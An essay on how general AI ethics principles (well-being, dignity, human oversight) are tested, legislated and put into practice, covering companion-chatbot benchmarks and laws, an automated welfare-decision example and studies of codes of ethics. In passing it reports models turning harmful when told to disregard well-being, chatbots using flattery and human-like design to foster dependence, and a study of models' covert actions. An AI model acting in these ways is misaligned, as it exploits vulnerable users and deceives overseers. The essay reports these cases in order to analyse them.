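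HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, tests models on about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The group tested models with their normal settings, with an instruction to put well-being first, and with an instruction to disregard it. Most models became harmful when told to disregard well-being. This matters because a company that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model writes its own instructions.

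Both benchmarks score chatbots' answers but don't track the people who receive them, so a high score doesn't show that anyone's life improved. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the text version gave empathetic replies most often (47% of its messages, compared with 29% for the neutral voice) and most often reminded people of the value of human connection. It would probably have scored best on a test of caring answers, but its users ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than voice users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot.

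Text and voice differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that caring answers are useless. A better test would randomly assign people to models with high or low scores and compare their well-being several months later. Fang and colleagues call for benchmarks based on social and psychological outcomes.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, and China has national rules. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

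| Rules | Start | Time limits and reminders | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | A notice at the start and at least every three hours that the user is talking to an AI | The state attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | A break reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors | People injured by a violation |
| California's Adam's Law | Main duties from July 2027 | Under-18s limited by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents |
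| China's rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | A reminder after two hours of continuous use | Government agencies |

New York's AI companion law protects adults as well as children. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund, as Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains.

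California's governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is much more detailed than SB 243. Companies that let children use their companion chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, using excessive flattery or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or help the child connect directly to a crisis line. Independent auditors will check whether companies comply.

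Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, and the duties that replace them do not start until 1 July 2027. Most new California laws take effect on 1 January, so California may not require break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027.

OpenAI supported Adam's Law, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. But companies have also tried to shape state laws to exempt some of their main products, according to McQue (2026) in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*.

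China's rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, education and work tools. Companies must not encourage addictive use and must intervene when users show signs of dependency or extreme distress, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that the rules also ban AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors. Companies must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

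American prosecutors have also turned to older laws. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, mainly under consumer protection law. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, they accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while allowing harm to minors to spread. Arizona also alleges that OpenAI hid its use of flattery and human-like design to make users dependent. To win these cases, the states must show that OpenAI deceived people or treated them unfairly, which they can do without defining well-being.

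The case of Character.AI also shows the weakness of voluntary measures. The popular companion service restricted minors' access to some features before its parent company went bankrupt. A coalition of 40 attorneys general warns that a buyer could reverse those restrictions (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

### How SB 243 answers the four questions

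The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is much more specific than the general well-being principles in soft law. It places duties on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state.

It also requires operators to make clear that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Operators may not run a chatbot without a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and they must publish details of that procedure. But the extra duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. Adam's Law deals with this by requiring companies either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children.

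The law is weakest on how to judge success. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but they don't have to find out whether the referrals helped. If a company reports 50,000 referrals, it may be good at detecting distress, its product may be causing distress, or it may be showing the hotline number to anyone who mentions something sad.

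Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They can also recover reasonable legal fees, without which few lawyers would take a $1,000 case. However, they must show that the violation caused the injury, which could be difficult if they were already unwell.

### Who decides what is good for an adult?

Suppose a 68-year-old widower talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every evening. He knows it is a machine and says these conversations are the best part of his day. His daughter thinks he should go out more. John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do something, though others may try to persuade them. On that view, the company can suggest the local bowls club but should not cut off his access to the chatbot.

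This argument is weaker if the company designed the chatbot to make him feel guilty about leaving. He would still be choosing to stay, but the company would have interfered with his choice. Rules against manipulation protect his ability to decide for himself, so they are easier to defend than rules against long conversations.

Break reminders interfere very little because a user can dismiss one in a second, but for the same reason they may not change anything. The trials don't show whether a reminder should come after one hour, two or three, since even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than half an hour a day.

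Age limits restrict people more, but they apply to people whose judgment is still developing, and under Adam's Law parents can change them. They can still be harsh on some teenagers, such as a 17-year-old who cannot change the two-hour limit because she is estranged from her parents and has nobody to link to her account. If a company chooses to give everyone the protections meant for children, an adult like the widower could also have his conversation stopped after an hour until he proves his age.

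Refusals need a stronger justification than measures that leave users a choice within the service. Refusing to explain a method of suicide is easy to defend, because a crisis may pass but death is irreversible. Refusing to imitate a widower's late wife is harder to defend. The imitation might keep him from accepting her death, or it might comfort him, and the company knows much less than he does about which is true.

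Before China's rules took effect, the companies behind the AI apps Doubao and Qwen announced that they would disable the personalised characters that users had created, including companions. Users protested about losing their chat histories, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). The rules on dependency did not require companies to remove companions for all adults, but doing so may have been simpler than working out which users were dependent. Losing a companion at a few days' notice could itself harm a dependent user.

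Companies could reduce the conflict by letting adults set limits in advance. The widower could set the chatbot in the morning to say goodnight at nine, and make that setting hard to change in the evening. The company would then be helping him follow his own judgment. It could also compare people's intended and actual conversation times, which would be a better measure of their well-being than total minutes.

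## Can such general principles settle conflicts and change conduct?

A widower can decide for himself whether evening conversations are worth a later bedtime. A public body has to make choices like this for thousands of people at once, and human oversight, dignity and well-being may support different choices.

Suppose a welfare office decides 10,000 disability benefit claims a year, and its officials get 1,200 (12%) wrong. In a careful trial, an automated assessor gets 7% wrong, which would be 700 a year. But most claimants tell the office they want a person to decide.

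The principle of well-being seems to support using the software, because 500 fewer people would receive the wrong decision, and a wrongful refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent. But some claimants would be distressed to have a machine judge their illness.

Dignity seems to favour the officials, at least for anyone who believes in a right to a human decision. But a supporter of the software could reply that an office shows disabled people little respect if it knowingly makes 500 more mistakes about them.

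The principle of human oversight doesn't clearly support either side. Officials could check the software's decisions, but if they overturn too many correct ones, the office might lose some of the accuracy that made the software attractive.

### UNESCO's rule for conflicts

The OECD does not rank its principles. It calls them "complementary" and asks people to consider them as a whole, which doesn't help an office choose between them when it can't satisfy them all.

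UNESCO accepts that its values and principles may be in tension, and calls for a "contextual assessment" that respects human rights and takes account of proportionality, the idea that a measure should go no further than its aim requires. Any limit on people's rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. UNESCO says this will typically involve consulting a broad range of people and assessing the likely effects.

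The welfare office could apply this rule to two opposite policies. The software could decide every claim, with officials hearing appeals, or officials could decide every claim without the software.

| What UNESCO asks for | Case for the software | Case for the officials |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate aim | Paying the right people more often | Giving claimants the human decision they want |
| Proportionality | Appeals limit the harm from the software's mistakes | The office avoids technology it can manage without |
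| Respect for human rights | Fewer disabled people wrongly lose support | Every claimant can explain their case to a person |
| A human decision where effects are hard to reverse | The office can reverse a refusal and pay what it owes | An official makes every decision |

Both policies pass. Critics could object that under the first, a refusal is hard to reverse if the claimant loses their home before the appeal, and that under the second, 500 extra mistakes are out of proportion to the benefit of a human decision. Both objections are reasonable, but UNESCO gives the office no way to decide which is stronger.

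The rule does exclude some policies, such as using software without a lawful basis or leaving claimants with nobody to contact about a refusal. UNESCO leaves the choice between the remaining options to the people in charge. That may be all a text for 194 countries can do, but a claimant who opposes the office's choice can't show that the choice broke the rule.

### Setting priorities in advance

The office could decide the case with a more specific rule. For example, it could let claimants choose a person instead of the software, as long as the office expects no more than 900 mistakes a year in total.

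| Share of claimants who choose a person | Mistakes by officials | Mistakes by the software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| 30% | 360 | 490 | 850 |
| 60% | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |

Under this rule, the office can offer everyone the choice if no more than 40% of claimants want a person. If 60% do, it has to restrict the choice, perhaps to people who would lose their main income if it refused them. The table assumes that officials and software are equally accurate whoever chooses them. In practice, people with complicated claims might be more likely to ask for a person, so the office would have to check the figures after a few months.

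This rule gives priority to the claimant's choice up to a limit, and to accuracy beyond it. Nobody can derive the limit of 900 from the principles of dignity or well-being, and another office could reasonably choose 750 or 1,100. But staff would know what to do, and critics would know exactly what they disagreed with. Setting the limit before the trial also makes it harder for managers to pick the cheaper policy and look for an ethical reason afterwards.

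Canada has a similar rule. According to an OECD (2024) report on how governments have implemented its recommendation, Canadian federal institutions must complete and publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The assessment assigns the system one of four impact levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. But the institution answers the assessment's questions itself, so it has some influence over the level.

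### What medicine has and AI lacks

Hospitals also work with general principles, and many use the four set out by the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect patients' autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be just. The EU expert group proposed a similar set for AI in 2019, before it drew up its seven requirements. But Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that principles work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

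The first is a common aim. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have fiduciary duties, meaning legal duties to put the patient's interests first. A company that sells a benefits assessor has duties to its shareholders and a contract with the welfare office. The claimant is not its client and may want something quite different from what the office wants.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association first published a code of ethics in 1847 and has since expanded it into detailed opinions and standards. Some of the most important changes in medical ethics followed terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 responded to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 responded to American abuses, including a study in Tuskegee that left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI developers come from many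 disciplines and have no comparable shared history. They may never see the people their work affects, and Mittelstadt cites research that links such distance to unethical behaviour.

The third condition is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice. When treating patients, doctors mostly follow hospital policies, earlier cases and ethics committee decisions, in which others have already worked out what the four principles require. They rarely consult the principles themselves. Methods also exist for building values into software, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where deadlines and profits matter less than in companies.

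Finally, medicine has enforcement. A negligent doctor can be sued and lose their licence. Software engineers in most countries don't need a licence, so a professional body can expel a member but can't stop that person from working.

Mittelstadt therefore warned against treating agreement on principles as agreement on what to do. Two companies can sincerely promise to respect dignity and build very different systems. He called for licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build for the public sector. An engineer who hid a known fault in the benefits assessor could then lose the right to do such work. Licensing would be hard to apply fairly, because large teams build these systems and often no single person understands the whole.

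The comparison may overstate how well principles have worked in medicine. As Mittelstadt acknowledges, medical codes did not prevent every abuse, and doctors also work under financial pressure. Medicine took more than a century to get from its first American code to the Belmont Report, so AI ethics could be at an earlier stage of the same process.

Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that a principled approach "could be deemed successful" if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system uses. The EU AI Act has since created enforceable duties for providers and deployers, which were a large part of what was missing. But it doesn't require a software company to put a claimant's interests before its own, so it only partly meets Mittelstadt's standard.

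### Are principles just public relations?

A more hostile criticism is that companies publish principles to look responsible and keep regulators away. Wörsdörfer (2023), in *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0*, describes this concern about "ethics-washing" and argues that voluntary codes lack monitoring, enforcement and sanctions. He also warns of "ethics shopping", in which a company moves work to countries with weaker rules, which it could do without changing its published principles.

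It is hard to prove why a company published its principles, so a better test is whether it ever gives up money because of them. In June 2018, after employees protested over a military contract, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. This looks like a real sacrifice, although Google also lacked some of the required certifications. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons.

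Google's principles therefore seem to have had some influence on its conduct, but they couldn't bind the company once its managers changed their minds. Outsiders had no legal way to hold it to the pledge. This suggests that describing the principles as "public relations" is too simple, but it supports the complaint about enforcement.

### An experiment with 168 developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a code of ethics influences software developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is one of the largest professional bodies in computing, and its code covers all computing, not only AI.

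The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just become lead developer at a new company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of it with a link to the full text.

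Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum or from an earlier study of business ethics. One resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any scenario, for students or professionals. In the Volkswagen scenario, 43% of the professionals who saw the code (21 of 49) were willing to build the cheating software, compared with 38% of those who did not (21 of 56).

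The sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. The code's effect on the share of professionals willing to cheat could plausibly have been anywhere from a 13-percentage-point decrease to a 24-point increase. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they might have found a difference with a larger sample. They also measured what people thought they would do, which may differ from what they do when a manager is waiting for an answer.

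People in the control group had just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement of ethics. It did not test whether either is better than nothing. Some earlier studies in other fields found that people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, while others found no effect.

More encouragingly, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories had chosen to build the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to build it. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Still, the result fits the history of medical ethics, in which doctors learned from particular scandals what general duties meant.

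Enforcement probably matters more than wording. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of unethical behaviour at work, which found that merely having a code had no detectable effect. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Participants in the ACM experiment read the code once and faced no consequences for ignoring it.

Training AI models on written rules greatly reduced their covert actions in a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Developers can repeat the rules to a model thousands of times and correct every breach, which no employer can do with its staff.

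### The case for general wording

Defenders of general principles can accept most of this and still think the principles are useful. Their first argument is that vague wording makes agreement possible. According to *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, now endorse the OECD's AI principles. These jurisdictions would probably not have agreed on a text that explained exactly why people matter or which decisions a machine may make.

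The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that, when the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was being drafted, people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights, provided nobody asked them why. Similarly, a Catholic and a Kantian can both oppose a benefits system that humiliates disabled people, although one appeals to God and the other to reason. They can change the system without first settling that disagreement.

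This argument works best when people want the same result for different reasons. But in the welfare office, one side wants the software and the other wants officials. Both can sign a statement in favour of dignity and well-being, which hides their disagreement until someone has to buy the software or cancel the order.

The second argument is that people can make principles specific later, case by case. The philosopher Henry Richardson described this method, called specification, in 1990. People specify a general norm by adding who must do what, when and how, while keeping its original purpose. For example, "respect autonomy" becomes "get a patient's consent before surgery". Doctors then add an exception for an unconscious patient who would die without an operation.

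The welfare office could do the same with dignity:

1. Treat every claimant with respect.
2. Don't end anyone's benefit before they have had a chance to explain their situation.
3. Offer them a meeting with an official who can change the decision, at least ten days before the payments stop.

The third step specifies what staff must do, and an inspector could check whether they did it. But each step involves a choice. The office could have offered a phone call instead of a meeting, or 30 days instead of ten. Mittelstadt argues that wide agreement on the first step therefore does not justify the third, which needs its own reasons.

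That is correct, but the first step is still needed because the general principle lets the office judge its own rule. Officials who kept every appointment but read out the same refusal each time would follow the third step perfectly, yet a claimant could still point to the first and object that nobody had listened. General principles can also help employees. McNamara and colleagues note earlier research suggesting that a code gives staff a reason to decline unethical work.

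### What happened after 2019?

If this defence is right, the general principles of 2019 should have led to more specific rules. Human oversight fits this prediction best. The EU expert group made it one of its seven requirements, and within five years the AI Act gave providers and deployers separate oversight duties. But the meaning of "effective" oversight is still unsettled, and the duties will start more than eight years after the expert group published its guidelines.

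Dignity also led to specific rules, but mostly ones worded in other terms. For example, it helps to justify three of the AI Act's bans, whose legal tests use more concrete language. A defender of the principle could say that legislators succeeded in making it specific, while a sceptic could reply that they had to replace the word before they could enforce anything. The two disagree mainly about whether legislators needed the word to begin with. Appeals to dignity have not yet led to binding rules on autonomous weapons.

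Well-being fits this pattern least well. EU legislators left it in the non-binding parts of the AI Act. American lawmakers wrote detailed laws on companion chatbots more in response to a specific harm, the deaths of teenagers such as Adam Raine, than to anything the OECD or the expert group wrote.

The order of events doesn't prove that the principles caused the later laws. The GDPR already restricted automated decisions before the expert group met, so legislators can write such rules without a set of AI principles. But the AI Act's recitals list the group's seven requirements, which is good evidence that the group's work influenced the drafting.

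### Turning principles into measures

AIOLIA, an EU-funded research project, has tried specifying principles with organisations that develop or use AI. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) reports on six European cases, including medical and security uses. Academics and practitioners first chose the principles that mattered in each case, then divided them into components and listed measures for each. Traceability, for example, is a component of transparency, and an organisation can support it by keeping logs.

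They ended up with 12 principles and 175 practical measures, 101 technical and 74 organisational. This is far more detail than any of the international documents contain, and it answers the objection that nobody can turn such principles into tasks.

The results for the three principles were uneven. Dignity was not among the 12. Well-being appeared in one case, where the partners took it to mean the well-being of individual users, not of society. Human oversight was the only principle with no organisational measures, which is odd because oversight depends so much on staff, training and authority. This is probably partly due to how the researchers sorted the measures, since defined oversight roles and human checks on important decisions appear elsewhere in their results.

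Who took part also affected which measures were chosen. One partner observed that data scientists tend to favor technical solutions and lawyers governance. If only engineers specify what oversight means for the benefits assessor, the office may get an excellent logging system but have no staff with time to read the logs.

Partners warned that staff could become "passive validators" of AI decisions, and that organisations might later replace specialists with people who can't spot subtle errors. They also found it easier to talk about risk than about ethics. Bayerl and colleagues recommend using the language of risk in workplaces, which is sensible if it gets people to take part. But it could also lead a company to focus on risks to itself, such as lawsuits, and overlook a claimant who is unlikely to sue.

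The project shows that organisations can write specific measures, but not that the measures work. Some of the systems were still at an early stage, so the partners had to describe safeguards they planned to introduce.

### What governments and companies report

UNESCO has developed a readiness assessment to help countries find out what they would need to carry out its recommendation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that nearly 60 countries, mostly in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, have assessed their readiness and drawn up plans with UNESCO's help. The report describes implementation as still at an early stage.

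These assessments mainly examine laws, institutions and skills. The OECD's 2026 page *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* notes that Cambodia has no finalised national AI strategy. India's assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 people and covered governance, the workforce and infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*. A government can learn a lot from such an assessment, but it could have a strategy, a data protection law and a new AI agency while its welfare office still wrongly refused 1,200 people a year.

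The OECD's 2024 report has the same limitation. By then, 41 of the 46 countries that had adopted the OECD's recommendation had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, more than 300 of which related to the principle on inclusive growth and well-being. One was a French programme that helps small businesses adopt AI. The programme may be good, but its inclusion shows how easily a policy can count as implementing that principle.

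Governments had mostly issued non-binding guidelines on human-centred values, which include dignity. The OECD concluded that there was "progress" on this principle and on well-being, citing mostly policies that governments had reported themselves. It also acknowledged that monitoring and evaluation of national strategies were "still rare", and that some governments found it hard to put the principles into practice.

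The largest study of companies is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers used public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* gives the main results:

| What companies report | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
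| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Some kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| Following a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |

Companies are more than three times as likely to report a strategy as they are to report a policy on human oversight. Of those that assess AI's impact, only 7% report assessing its effects on human rights, which would be about 2% of the whole sample.

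These figures measure what companies disclose. An article from Thomson Reuters states that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but Digital Watch says more carefully that they do not report conducting any. Some may conduct assessments and keep them private. Disclosures can also overstate oversight, since a company can publish a policy that its staff have never read.

### From a policy to a better decision

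A principle has to pass through several stages before it helps anyone. A welfare office, for example, must adopt a policy, its staff must follow it, and claimants must be better off as a result. Each stage can fail separately. If the office promises a meeting with an official to anyone who asks, and 3,000 claimants ask when there are only enough staff for 900 meetings, the policy would still count as a success in a survey of policies. Even if officials held all 3,000 meetings but never changed a decision, that would count as a success in a survey of practice.

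A ministry that ran 40 such offices could test the whole sequence by introducing the new rule in 20 of them, chosen at random, and in the other 20 a year later. During that year, independent assessors who didn't know which office had made a decision would re-examine a sample from each group. If 30% of claimants chose a person, the error rate should fall from 12% to about 8.5%. The assessors would need to check roughly 2,000 decisions from each group, because in samples of 200 a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.
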